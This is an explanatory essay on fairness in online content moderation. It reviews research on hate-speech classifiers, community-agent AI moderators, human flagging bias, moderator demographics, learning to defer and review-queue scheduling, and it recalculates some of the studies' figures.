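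Sabadin and colleagues describe AfriHate, a collection of abusive and hateful posts in fifteen African languages, labelled by native speakers who know the local culture. There too, accuracy depended heavily on the language. Many people also mix languages within a post or write one language in another's script, and most safety tests contain no such text. A platform can quickly translate its policy into Hausa, but without labelled Hausa posts it cannot tell how well the model applies the policy.

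### AI agents in place of community members

If models lack a community's knowledge, developers can try to supply it with each post. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) presents a system in which an AI moderator can consult "community agents", AI agents that stand in for the targeted groups. The moderator receives a post and the name of the group it concerns, and either decides whether the post is hate speech or asks for advice. If it asks for advice, the system looks up the group on Wikipedia and builds a community agent from the pages it finds. The moderator takes this agent's opinion into account. If someone writes that they want America to return to how things were in the South, for example, Wikipedia's pages on slavery and segregation explain what the writer may be praising.

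All the agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers tested them on a hundred short texts about each of six groups: Black, Asian, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people, and women. The texts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements in which nearly all the hate is implicit.

| Method | Hateful texts caught | Harmless texts left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 42% | 98% |
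| Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | 59% | 96% |
| Moderator with community agents | 75% | 97% |
| Same moderator without the agents | 35% | 100% |

The last row makes the agents look more useful than they are. Without them, the moderator did worse than the same model with a plain prompt and caught none of the hateful texts about LGBTQ people. It seems to have let doubtful texts through when it could not ask for help. Step-by-step reasoning is a fairer comparison, and the agents beat it by 16 percentage points, a substantial gain against the kind of abuse that classifiers miss most. The system still missed a remark that most people working at cinema snack counters are Asian, which sounds neutral unless the reader recognises the stereotype.

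No member of any of the six groups took part in building the agents, although Gajewska and colleagues describe their design as capturing the expert knowledge of marginalised communities. Wikipedia covers segregation well but is a poor source on how friends tease each other. Paid crowdworkers labelled the test texts, and the test did not examine reclaimed slurs. With a single agent per group, the moderator gets one opinion from each, whereas the annotators of the 300 posts had several. If the agent for gay men approves of the Pride caption, the system cannot register that some gay men object.

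*Mod-Guide* (2026) uses material that Indigenous ethnic and religious minority communities supplied. When someone writes an insensitive post, the system searches this material for relevant passages and adds them to the language model's prompt before the model gives feedback. The model then relies on what members of these groups chose to explain, but the collection will go out of date unless they keep adding to it.

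## Are human moderators fairer, and does it matter who they are?

Classifiers and language models both misread marginalised users' speech. Passing doubtful posts to people helps only if people make different mistakes from the software. When researchers gave both people and software posts by users describing racism they had experienced, both made the same mistake.

### Accounts of racism on a neighbourhood platform

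In the Stanford doctoral thesis *Won't you be my neighbor?*, Lee (2023) used millions of posts from a social network for neighbours. The network is probably Nextdoor, which Lee's supervisor had a grant to study, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Double Jeopardy*. Lee compared posts about racial discrimination in the users' own neighbourhoods with other people's accounts of bad experiences unrelated to race. Because people in both groups may be angry, any difference between them is harder to attribute to anger alone.

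Algorithms and people both censored the accounts of racism more than the other complaints. The published version of the study covers five moderation algorithms widely used on major platforms, including the newest large language models at the time. The people were ordinary users flagging posts for removal, so the result applies more to user reports and community moderation than to trained reviewers.

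Having people review the posts that software flags can reduce wrongful removals and still widen the relative gap between accounts of racism and other complaints. In an invented example, software wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 accounts of racism and 50 of 1,000 other complaints. Reviewers uphold 40 per cent of the flags on accounts of racism and 20 per cent of the rest, so the platform removes 40 accounts of racism and 10 other complaints. Human review has saved 100 of the 150 flagged posts, but accounts of racism are now four times as likely to be removed as other complaints, up from twice as likely with software alone.

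Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues (2024) collected racial microaggressions (everyday slights and insults) from social media, along with posts in which Black users recalled experiencing them, and checked their labels with Black workshop participants. Language models could distinguish the two with high accuracy. But moderation systems judge whether a post is toxic, and a post that repeats a racist remark to complain about it can look toxic. People can surely tell the difference too, but perhaps some flag the post because they take it as an accusation against the neighbourhood or feel that the subject doesn't belong there.

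The harm extends beyond the post's author. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who witnessed this kind of suppression had a worse view of the community and of their place in it. Lee found that onlookers also felt more alienated from the platform. A wrongful removal appears only once in a table of moderation errors, however many community members notice it. The experiment measured attitudes, though, not whether people who felt less welcome went on to post less.

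How a platform picks its moderators can make this worse. According to Vice's *Nextdoor Knows Its Users Are Racist*, an algorithm chose very active Nextdoor users as volunteer moderators, called leads, who then picked other leads. At one point, leads were regularly removing posts that supported Black Lives Matter protests. BuzzFeed News' *Nextdoor Says It Supports Black Lives Matter* describes a user called Huston who asked why her post had disappeared. A lead replied that it concerned national and state politics rather than local matters, that it broke a policy on soliciting donations, and that users should not treat Nextdoor "as a soapbox". These rules are neutral on paper, but a rule against national politics falls hardest on people whose local problems are also national ones, because the lead decides whether their posts count as local.

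### Do people report the post or the person?

If neighbours flag descriptions of racism more often, they might be reacting to the subject or to the author. Feezell, Conroy and colleagues tested whether the author matters in *Who Gets Flagged?* (2023). In July 2021 they showed 2,500 members of an American survey panel four short imitation Twitter feeds. Each feed had one inflammatory post and two harmless ones, and participants ticked any they would report for breaking community standards.

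The inflammatory posts were crude but, in the researchers' judgement, within the rules. One called all police officers racist, and another advocated torturing terrorists. The researchers varied the name and photograph so that the same words appeared to come from a Black man, a Black woman, a white man, a white woman or someone unidentifiable. They expected participants to report women and Black people more, and to be more lenient towards posters of their own race or gender.

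None of the identified authors drew significantly more reports than the anonymous one, and people who shared the author's race or gender were not significantly more or less likely to report a post. But Democrats were more likely than Republicans to report each of the four posts. Women reported two of the four more often than men did, and older people reported two of the four more often than younger people did.

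This is moderately good news about strangers' snap judgements, but the experiment had limits. Participants knew they were taking a survey, and their median age was 49.5, compared with 40 for Twitter users. Stock photographs carry signals besides race. All the posts concerned police, politicians, terrorists or activists, so the experiment could not detect a reaction to a Black user writing about being Black, or writing in African American English. Participants also acted alone, whereas the account deletions in Are's research often followed repeated, malicious reports.

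Together with Lee's results, it suggests that the subject of a post may matter more than the poster's face. If so, hiding names and photographs from reviewers would do little to help someone describing discrimination, because the description itself attracts the flags.

Political commitment can bias moderators as well. Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet* describes experiments on people who were strongly "fused" with a cause, meaning that they saw it as part of who they were. They deleted about 16 per cent of comments they agreed with politically and a larger share of those they opposed, whether or not the opposing comments were offensive. Less committed people deleted about 20 per cent of both kinds. A volunteer who becomes a moderator out of devotion to a cause may therefore judge its critics less fairly than someone who cares less about it.

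### When one side has more power

In many moderation decisions, one person has reported another. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied how people judge such conflicts when one side is more powerful. Their cases came from Dianping, a Chinese review platform where volunteers vote on who is right when customers and businesses argue over reviews.

The researchers took 100 real disputes and made altered copies, each with one added cue. For example, they added a line to one side's statement citing platform rules, threatening consequences or offering compensation. Fifty people judged 70 disputes each, on a five-point scale from strong support for the merchant to strong support for the customer. Half of them also saw a suggestion they believed came from an AI.

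Without suggestions, five of the ten cues moved judgements significantly towards the merchant, often regardless of which side used them. Participants took a merchant's offer of compensation as a sign of sincerity, and a customer's request for a discount as opportunism. They found technical terms persuasive when a merchant used them but pretentious when a customer did. One participant said that a customer's threat was more like an emotional outburst because the customer couldn't enforce it.

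The table gives the size of each shift towards the merchant, measured as the average change divided by how much the changes varied (Cohen's $d_z$). Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Cue added to a statement | People alone | People with an "AI" suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Citing the platform's rules | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Threatening consequences | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Offering or requesting compensation | 0.38 | 0.36 |
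| Technical language | 0.24 | not significant |
| Extra text | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Linking to an outside source | not significant | 0.31 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the suggestions reduced four of the five biases, removing one entirely, but strengthened the fifth and added a new one. The figures support a more modest claim. The effect of threats roughly halved and that of technical language disappeared, but the effects of compensation and length hardly changed. With ten cues and only 25 people in each group, some of the smaller effects may also be due to chance. The same test statistic appears for three different comparisons, which looks like a copying error, so the second column may not be fully reliable.

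The two biases that grew both concern claims that look as if someone has checked them. The links the researchers inserted led nowhere and the AI suggestion had verified nothing, yet one participant trusted citations more "given the verification by AI". This is a form of over-reliance, in which a reviewer assumes the checking is done because a machine was involved. On a platform, it could benefit a harasser who quotes the guidelines at the person reporting him.

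Suggestions that gave reasons against one side's argument moved judgements significantly towards the customer, but those that gave reasons for a side, or mixed reasons for and against, had no significant effect. Participants said that criticism exposed a flaw they had missed, whereas supporting reasons repeated what they already thought.

The researchers, not an AI, wrote the suggestions, using the verdicts and reasons of Dianping's volunteers, so the advice was probably better than a real system's. No one saw the same advice labelled as human, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI label from the effect of sensible advice.

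The participants, who were 26 on average, judged complaints about bakeries and hotels, so applying the result to marginalised users is an inference, though a reasonable one. A person who reports abuse may write angrily, at length and in dialect, and the person they accuse may answer in calm official language. Li and colleagues cite earlier field research in which moderators with vague policies and heavy workloads were stricter with people who wrote directly or in the vernacular.

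To counter these biases, they propose calling the parties "Subject A" and "Subject B" and showing reviewers a summary of the case with and without the persuasive cue. They also suggest labelling AI advice with phrases such as "to be verified". They didn't test any of these ideas. Anonymity would work poorly for reclaimed slurs, where the right decision often depends on who is speaking.

### Changing who decides, in simulation

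A platform could also change who its moderators are. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026; a different Lee) estimate the effect of doing so, using existing data in which 16,221 American adults, recruited through a site for paid online tasks, rated 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each person scored a comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, then said whether it should stay up, whether it should be removed, or whether that depended on the context. The typical comment had about five ratings. The main analysis counts only "should be removed" as a vote for removal, and 15 per cent of answers fell into this category.

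Women were slightly more likely than men to want the same comments removed, at 33 per cent against 30. The figure was 39 per cent for Asian respondents, 35 for Black respondents and 33 for Hispanic respondents, all higher than for white respondents. It was 33 per cent for lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) respondents, against 31 for everyone else. These percentages cover only comments on which people disagreed.

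The simulation then turns these answers into moderation decisions:

1. The computer draws a team of 20 moderators from the respondents to match a chosen mix, for example 90 per cent men. Weights keep the team's other traits, such as age and education, close to those of a reference population.
2. It gathers every comment that at least one team member rated.
3. For each comment, it picks one of the members who rated it at random. If that person had said "should be removed", the comment disappears.
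4. It compares the average toxicity of the comments before and after, using each group's own ratings, and repeats the process 2,000 times with new teams.

The result for each group is the share of toxicity that moderation removes:

$$\text{Toxicity reduction} = \frac{\mu_{\text{before}} - \mu_{\text{after}}}{\mu_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose women rate four comments 0, 1, 3 and 4, an average of 2. If the moderator removes the comment rated 4, the remaining three average 1.33, so women's toxicity reduction is 33 per cent.

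Women's reduction falls from 22.5 to 12 per cent as the share of men among the moderators rises from 10 to 90 per cent. Other groups also do better when more moderators share their identity. When most moderators aren't LGB, the reduction is about 10 per cent for LGB users and 18 per cent for others. LGB users catch up only when about 40 per cent of moderators are LGB, though LGB people make up only about 6 per cent of the American population in the survey the researchers used. Black users get a reduction of nearly 30 per cent when most moderators are Black, but the smallest reduction of any racial group under almost every other mix of moderators.

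Chen and Lee also built teams to match real populations. According to published figures, 76 per cent of Reddit's volunteer moderators are men. A team matched to them reduced toxicity by 15.0 per cent for men and 12.1 per cent for women. A team that mirrored the American public reduced it more for women, by 17.5 per cent against 14.9 per cent for men. Even that team protected Black and LGB users least. Across all four realistic teams, the reduction was 9.3 to 11.4 per cent for LGB users, against 14 to 18 per cent for everyone else, and 10.6 to 13.5 per cent for Black users.

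Having several moderators decide together doesn't solve this. When five moderators decide by majority vote, LGB users need a team that is about 70 per cent LGB to catch up, and Black users need one that is about 60 per cent Black to catch up with white users. The researchers had to use a model to estimate many of these votes because few comments had enough real ones.

### What the simulation leaves out

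The simulation measures protection but not wrongful removal. Removing a comment raises a group's score whenever the group finds it more toxic than average, whether or not the comment breaks a rule. The average rating across the collection was about 1, "slightly toxic", so removing many merely unpleasant comments would count as an improvement. A team that deleted every heated argument about racism might score very well. Nobody recorded whose comments were removed or how the removal affected them.

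How much it matters who the moderators are depends on the decision rule. If five moderators judged independently and each had a 15 per cent chance of wanting to remove a comment, a majority vote would remove it less than 3 per cent of the time. If one objection were enough, they would remove it 56 per cent of the time. In the simulation, the choice of moderators matters most under the one-objection rule. Raising the share of women moderators from 10 to 90 per cent shifts the gap between women and men by 33 percentage points, compared with 12 when one moderator decides. The one-objection rule gives minority moderators the strongest veto over abuse, but it also lets any moderator remove the minority's speech, including someone who dislikes the Pride clip.

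Part of the weak protection of Black and LGB users may come from measuring protection as a percentage reduction in average toxicity. Both groups rated the same comments about 0.3 points more toxic. If moderation lowers one group's average from 1.00 to 0.85, the reduction is 15 per cent. For a group that rates every comment 0.3 higher, the same removals lower the average from 1.30 to 1.15, which is under 12 per cent. The difference is close to the gaps in the simulation, though real ratings won't differ by the same amount on every comment. Chen and Lee interpret the result as showing that moderators overlook the particular kinds of toxicity that Black users see. That would not follow if the percentage measure produced the gap, though Black users would still be left with more of what they find toxic.

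People also don't always want to remove the comments they find toxic. Compared with white respondents, Black respondents had about three times the odds of removing a comment they rated not toxic at all, but less than half the odds of removing one they rated extremely toxic. LGB respondents differed from others in a similar direction. Some may prefer to leave hateful comments up so that others can see and answer them, and some may have rushed through a paid survey. Either way, a moderator who belongs to a group doesn't necessarily remove what the group finds worst.

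The in-group effect is probably somewhat exaggerated for small groups. Only 48 per cent of the comments had a rating from any Black respondent, and three-quarters of those had just one. When the simulation picks that person as moderator, it judges their decision against their own opinion of the comment. The effect remains when a model fills in the missing votes, but the researchers adjusted that model using the same ratings. The result for women and men is more reliable because most comments had ratings from several women and several men.

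The figures for Hispanic users are the least reliable, as they rest on 462 people who rated 12 per cent of the comments. In the main simulation, the toxicity reduction for Hispanic users falls from 26.6 per cent with a representative team to about 15 per cent with the realistic teams. With modelled votes, it falls by only three or four percentage points.

The respondents were members of the public giving their own opinions, not applying a platform's policy. Professional reviewers have rules and training, which should narrow the differences between groups. The simulation is therefore a better model of user reports, volunteer moderation and crowdworkers whose labels classifiers learn to imitate than of professional moderation. It excludes nonbinary people, because there were too few to simulate, and doesn't look at disability or religion.

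Individuals disagreed far more than groups did. Agreement among the respondents was 0.14, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while the average gap between women and men was three percentage points. The decision on any single post will usually depend more on which individual reviews it than on that person's gender or race. Over millions of decisions, individual differences average out but group differences remain, so the make-up of the whole workforce still matters.

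### Recruiting from the affected groups

In the simulation, recruiting more moderators from marginalised groups helps, but no single team can meet every group's needs. If a team were 60 per cent Black and 70 per cent LGB, at least 30 per cent of its members would have to be both, and it would still have few Asian or Hispanic moderators. A platform could approach these shares only by sending particular posts to particular moderators.

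Assigning more Black reviewers to posts about Black people would concentrate the abuse on those reviewers. If 15 per cent of a platform's reviewers are Black, roughly their share of the American population, and it requires 60 per cent Black panels for posts about Black people, each Black reviewer will read four times as many of these posts as under random assignment. These posts will include most of the racist abuse.

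*Online racism, online mental health engagement, depression, and suicide risk* summarises research in which Black, Asian American and Pacific Islander adults aged 18 to 29 linked online racism to symptoms of depression and suicidal thoughts. It counts both being targeted and witnessing racism against one's own group. The participants were not moderators, and people who already feel suicidal may spend more time online, so the size of the risk to a paid reviewer is unknown. It is still unfair to ask the people this abuse targets to read most of it for the same pay as colleagues who read spam. A platform that recruits reviewers from these groups for this work should at least limit how much abuse they read each day, pay for their expertise and let them refuse such posts without penalty.

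People who share an identity don't always agree either, as the Black annotators' disagreements about the n-word showed. A single Black reviewer on a team adds one person's opinion, but colleagues may treat it as the opinion of a whole community.

### Giving some labels more weight

Platforms can also keep their labellers and change how much each one's judgement counts. Chen and Lee recommend jury learning, in which a model learns to predict how each labeller would judge a post. The platform specifies a jury, for example half women and a third Black, and the system returns the verdict that jury would probably reach. The platform can then rerun the post with a different jury to see whether the outcome changes.

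Ordinary training treats the majority label as the truth, which is a weakness when labellers disagree. Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles to Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* describes a set of tweets in which 5 per cent were called hate speech by a majority of labellers, but only 1.3 per cent by all of them. Conventional models score 0.95 on a common accuracy measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When researchers accounted for the disagreement, the score fell to at most 0.73.

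Jury learning also spares people from judging more posts, since it reuses judgements that labellers have already made. But it needs enough of those judgements, and it can flatten the differences it is meant to preserve, because a simulated juror is most likely to side with the majority on the posts where a real one would dissent. Chen and Lee built a model of this kind to fill in missing votes in their data. It scored 0.84 on the same measure when predicting individual decisions, against 0.74 for a model that saw only the text. On the most toxic comments, however, it initially reproduced only about half of the real gap between groups. After a correction, it recovered 69 to 81 per cent.

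Somebody must also choose the jury. If a platform gives gay labellers extra weight on posts about gay people, it is making a political decision about whose judgement counts, which a majority vote would have hidden. Making that decision explicit is arguably an advantage, provided the platform publishes the jury's make-up.

### Better instructions

Changing the instructions can change decisions without replacing the people who make them, as Sap and colleagues found when they told crowdworkers a tweet's likely dialect. The Allen School (2019), the University of Washington's computer science department, reports that workers without this information called 55 per cent of the tweets offensive but were personally offended by only 33 per cent. Many were therefore guessing what would upset somebody else. That is hard to judge without knowing the dialect, and adding a sentence of context takes little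 effort.

The same approach worked on people's accounts of experiencing racism. In the last part of the research that began with Lee's thesis, the team reworded the platform guidelines that people saw before deciding whether to flag a post. The new wording reduced the silencing of these accounts among people across the political spectrum. That breadth is encouraging because Democrats and Republicans report at very different rates, so a remedy that persuaded only one side would leave many of the flags in place. Lee calls this an empathy intervention, intended to help readers respond to the person who has been hurt.

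Rewording the guidelines has the fewest drawbacks of these remedies. It doesn't require listing anyone's race or sexuality, or sending more abuse to the people it is meant to help. It could also reach every group that makes decisions, from users about to report a post to paid reviewers. The effect may not last once people have seen the same text fifty times, so a platform should test that before relying on it.

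Rewording a rule also corrects only the mistake it addresses. Guidelines that protect accounts of racism do not protect reclaimed slurs or trans users' selfies, which would each need their own wording and test. Some users will exploit the exception by presenting an attack on an ethnic group as a personal experience with one of its members. An exception can also make people more lenient towards real attacks, just as one made ShieldGemma more lenient. A trial of new guidelines should therefore include disguised attacks alongside genuine accounts, and count how many of each kind people flag.

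## Which posts should be sent to a person?

Better guidelines improve only the decisions that people make, and people see very few of the posts on a large platform. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023. That is about four million posts a month for each reviewer, so the platform needs a rule for choosing the few that a person will see.

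Researchers call this problem learning to defer. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes it from human oversight, in which a person sees the machine's verdict and accepts or overrules it. With deferral, a program assigns each post either to the machine or to a person, who decides alone. This takes less labour than oversight, and no AI suggestion can sway the reviewer, but nobody looks at the posts assigned to the machine.

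### What a review is worth

Suppose a model judges a post correctly with probability $s$. A mistake costs $M$, a review costs $R$, and reviewers themselves err at rate $h$. Leaving the post to the model costs $(1-s)M$ on average, and sending it to a reviewer costs $R + hM$. The platform should therefore escalate when

$$(1-s)M > R + hM, \quad\text{or}\quad 1-s > \frac{R}{M} + h.$$

If a mistake costs five times as much as a review, $R/M$ is 0.2, and reviewers who are wrong 5 per cent of the time should see every post with $s$ below 0.75. For reviewers who are wrong 15 per cent of the time, the threshold drops to 0.65, because a review is worth less when the reviewer is often wrong.

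This creates a problem for any group whose speech reviewers misread. The table gives a hypothetical example with 1,000 posts by a majority and 1,000 by a minority. All the posts have an $s$ of 0.70, and reviewers err three times as often on the minority's posts. The totals are measured in mistakes and include the expense of the reviews, converted to the same unit.

| | Mistakes if the model decides | Mistakes if reviewers decide | Cost: model | Cost: reviewers |
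|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority ($h$ = 5%) | 300 | 50 | 300 | 250 |
| Minority ($h$ = 15%) | 300 | 150 | 300 | 350 |

A platform that follows the rule sends the majority's posts to reviewers and leaves the minority's to the model. The majority ends up with 50 mistakes and the minority with 300, although the model was equally good on both groups and reviewers would have halved the minority's mistakes.

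The formula also shows two ways to fix this. Reviewers who understand the minority's speech would lower $h$. The platform could also decide that a mistake does more damage to someone who depends on the site for work or for contact with people like them. If it doubles $M$ for the minority, $R/M$ falls to 0.1 and the line returns to 0.75. The data can't determine $M$, so choosing it is a value judgement. $M$ can also differ between the two kinds of mistake. A platform that considers a missed threat worse than a wrongly deleted joke can review more of the posts that the model would leave up.

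### Confident mistakes

All of this assumes that $s$ is accurate, but in practice the platform takes it from the model. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.9 to 10,000 posts and is right on only 70 per cent of them. Since 0.9 is above 0.75, none of the posts goes to a reviewer. The platform expects 1,000 mistakes and gets 3,000. If the model had given a score of 0.7, reviewers with a 5 per cent error rate would have seen every post and made 500 mistakes. If the model is overconfident only about one group's posts, that group bears all the extra mistakes, and no reviewer sees the posts that would reveal the problem.

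Models are often overconfident. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six openly available general-purpose models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, and all six were overconfident, with average gaps between confidence and accuracy of 13 to 37 percentage points. A simple correction called temperature scaling shrank the gap by a factor of about three to six. It divides the log-odds of the model's answer by one number, the temperature, which is fitted to past mistakes. With a temperature of 3, for example, a reported confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.73, which is low enough to send the post to a person under the rule above.

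The correction lowers every score without changing the order of the posts. That is enough for a platform that reviews everything below a fixed score, but a platform that can review only its least certain 5 per cent will pick the same posts as before. The value of review then depends on whether the uncertain posts are the ones the model gets wrong. When Hu removed the least confident half of the items, as if people had reviewed them, the error rate on the rest fell from 17 to 8 per cent for Gemma-2-9B. For OLMo-2-7B, which missed 54 per cent of the harmful items, it fell only from 32 to 25 per cent. The models were small and not the latest, many of the items were requests to a chatbot, and Hu gives no results by group or dialect.

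Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, compared groups by filling 421 sentence templates from a standard test of hate speech detection with the names of seven groups, so that only the target changed. Four current language models all scored above 95 per cent on the test as a whole. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. The other two showed a small gap or none. When Hy4 missed a sentence, it often classed it as personal dislike of an individual, though it classed the same words about trans people as group hatred. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

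These were short test sentences, not real posts, but they show how a model that scores well overall can misread hate against a particular group. Escalation catches such mistakes only if the model's confidence is low when it makes them.

A classifier trained on a language model's labels may make a larger share of its mistakes with high confidence. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares hate speech classifiers for TikTok trained on human labels with others trained on language models' labels. Among the classifiers trained on human labels, 2 to 14 per cent of errors had a confidence above 0.9, compared with 11 to 30 per cent for labels from a GPT model and 21 to 39 per cent for labels from a Qwen model. Some of the classifiers trained on machine labels made fewer errors in total. If a platform sends only low-confidence posts to people, switching to machine labels could therefore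 improve its accuracy while a larger share of its remaining mistakes bypasses review.

### Why the model is unsure

One response is to estimate $s$ from several signals instead of trusting a single score. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), Bachar, Levi and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Zefr, had language models answer each moderation question with a single digit meaning "no", "yes", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". They recorded the probability of the chosen digit, its lead over the runner-up, how widely the probability was spread, the model's stated confidence, and whether it had picked one of the inconclusive answers. A small second model, trained on posts with known answers, used these signals to estimate whether the first model was right.

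The two kinds of doubt call for different remedies. With the Pride clip, the evidence is inconclusive if nothing shows whether the speaker is gay, and the definition is inconclusive if the policy doesn't say whether a reclaimed slur is allowed in a public caption. Bachar and colleagues would send cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and use cases with an unclear definition to improve the policy. A senior reviewer helps only if they can see something the model couldn't, such as the account or the replies. Clarifying the policy settles the matter for everyone who posts a similar clip. However, inconclusive answers made up under 5 per cent of the data, and the tests measured whether they helped to predict errors, not whether the model had named the right kind of doubt.

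The researchers tested the method on 1,680 English texts covering hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages covering death and war, drugs and alcohol, and content for children. Only the text results are therefore relevant to hate speech. The largest reported saving was for GPT-4o-mini on the texts, where the method cost \$38, compared with \$132 for the best single signal. On the videos, the method cut costs for some models and made no difference for others.

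The savings depend on a cost formula that contains a mistake. In this section's notation it is

$$C = M \times \text{missed} + (R - M) \times \text{caught} + R \times \text{needless},$$

where "missed" counts the model's mistakes that nobody reviewed, "caught" counts the mistakes that went to a reviewer, and "needless" counts reviews of posts the model had judged correctly. A caught mistake already lowers the cost by not appearing among the missed ones. The formula then subtracts $M$ for it again. As a result, escalation seems worthwhile at half the proper error rate. Bachar and colleagues set $R/M$ at about 0.64, so a review should pay only when the model is more than 64 per cent likely to be wrong, but under their formula 32 per cent is enough.

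The published scores make it possible to recount the costs for GPT-4o-mini, which made 150 mistakes on the 900 test items. At \$0.85 for a mistake and \$0.54 for a review, the results are:

| | Reviews | Mistakes caught | Reported cost | Recounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review at all | 0 | 0 | \$127 | \$127 |
| Best single signal | 331 | 117 | \$132 | \$207 |
| Combined signals | 148 | 105 | \$38 | \$118 |

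The combined signals are still clearly better at finding mistakes. About seven in ten of the posts they escalated were real errors, compared with about one in three for the best single signal. But the saving over no review shrinks from 70 per cent to 7 per cent, and even that smaller saving assumes that reviewers never err. If they err 5 per cent of the time, the cost rises to about \$125, and at 15 per cent it rises to about \$137, which is more than the cost of leaving every post to the model. The paper's check on other prices is also unreliable, because it shows the cost for GPT-4o-mini falling and then rising as reviews become more expensive. If the decisions stay the same, the cost can only rise.

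At a price ratio ($R/M$) of 0.64, reviewing a yes-or-no question is hardly ever worth the money, because a platform could simply reverse the verdicts of a model that is wrong more than half the time. The ratio is so high because $M$ covers the revenue Zefr expects to lose when customers notice errors and leave, but not the harm to the person who was silenced or abused. If $M$ included that harm, $R/M$ would fall and far more posts would deserve a reviewer.

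### When reviewers run out of time

The basic rule also works only if a reviewer is always available. When the number of reviewers is fixed, each post that joins the queue delays the ones behind it. Lykouris and Weng say that platforms usually handle this with two fixed thresholds. They remove posts above the higher one, keep posts below the lower one and queue everything in between. Lykouris and Weng show that this method can waste reviewers' time, partly because it uses only the average harm of each kind of post.

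In an invented example, mildly rude posts are equally likely to be harmful (+1) or harmless (−1), so their average score is 0. Posts with a certain slur are vicious attacks (+10) 70 per cent of the time and friendly uses (−10) 30 per cent of the time, so their average is +4. The thresholds send the rude posts to reviewers, because they are borderline, and delete all the posts with the slur. But without review, the average loss is 0.5 for each rude post and 3 for each post with the slur. An hour spent reviewing posts with the slur therefore does six times as much good as an hour spent on rude posts, and much of that good goes to people whose friendly posts would otherwise be deleted.

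Lykouris and Weng propose weighing the expected loss on a post against the number of similar posts already waiting. Reviewers also see posts with little at stake when the queue is short, but see only those with the most at stake when it is long. They prove that this method comes close to the best possible result, and in their simulations it clearly outperforms rules that ignore the queue.

Lykouris and Weng also address a problem that is probably more serious for marginalised users. A moderation model learns only from posts that reviewers see. If its early training data treated the slur in the Pride clip as hateful, the platform removes every such clip automatically, reviewers never get to correct the model, and the mistake can last indefinitely. A common remedy is to assume the worst plausible loss wherever data are scarce, which sends more unfamiliar posts to review. Lykouris and Weng show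 that this isn't enough, because it ignores what a decision on one post would teach the model about later ones. Their system therefore reserves one place in the queue for a post reviewed mainly to teach the model, and reviewers take that post first.

The method is supported by proofs and simulations but has not been tried on a platform, and it assumes that reviewers always judge a post's harm correctly. If they also misread the clip, the extra reviews will increase the model's confidence in its mistake.

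### Which post comes first

*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025), which has two co-authors at Meta, describes three ways that platforms order the posts in a review queue. Reviewers can start with the posts most likely to break the platform's rules, or with those that score highest when that likelihood is multiplied by the post's current views or by the views it is likely to get.

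They argue that all three handle uncertainty about views badly. In one of their examples, a text gets 2 views a day for five days. A video gets 3 on its first day, after which half of the videos get none and the other half get 6 a day for four more days. A new video can expect 15 views in all and a text only 10, so the existing rules put the video first. It would be better to review the text now and check on the video a day later. That costs 3 views, and reviewers can then skip the videos that nobody is watching. Their own formula therefore limits how much a post's possible future popularity can count:

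$$\text{priority} = p \times (\text{recent views} + \text{predicted later views, up to a cap}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the post breaks a rule. The researchers simulated it with real view counts from YouTube videos and made-up probabilities. The formula cut views of forbidden posts by at least 3.6 per cent, and reviewers could prevent as many such views as under the older rules with 11 to 20 per cent fewer reviews.

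Reviewers could spend the hours saved on harder cases, but counting views is a poor way to protect someone from harassment. A rumour with a 10 per cent chance of breaking a rule and 50,000 expected views scores 5,000. A threat in a reply that only its target will read scores less than 1, even if it almost certainly breaks the rules. The measure also doesn't count wrongful removals, because a deleted clip gets no views.

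In *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of how Reddit's volunteer moderators use their review queue, several said they checked filtered posts first, often to restore ones the filter had wrongly caught. Others prioritised posts by severity or age, or reviewed reports from people before those from software.

A wrong label can also put a post in the wrong place in the queue. Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024), in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, study queues in which a classifier sorts posts into categories of differing urgency. Suppose each day's delay does 1 unit of harm for an ordinary insult and 5 for an attack on a protected group, and that a fifth of the posts labelled as ordinary insults are really such attacks. The average harm from a day's delay in that category is then $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 5 = 1.8$, and the platform should use that figure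 when ranking the category. The researchers prove that a correction of this kind is close to optimal in a very busy queue. In a simulation with real online comments, it performed better than the best of 672 versions of a far more complicated machine-learning scheduler. The correction would partly make up for a model that mistakes misogyny for personal dislike, provided the platform measures that error separately for women.

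### Which remedies have been tested?

A platform could check its AI's confidence scores separately for each group and language. If the AI is right about only 70 per cent of the posts about women that it scores at 0.9, the platform can treat those scores as 0.7. This moves the posts up a shared review queue, although their order relative to each other stays the same. The platform can often tell from the text which group a post targets, so it doesn't need to know who wrote it.

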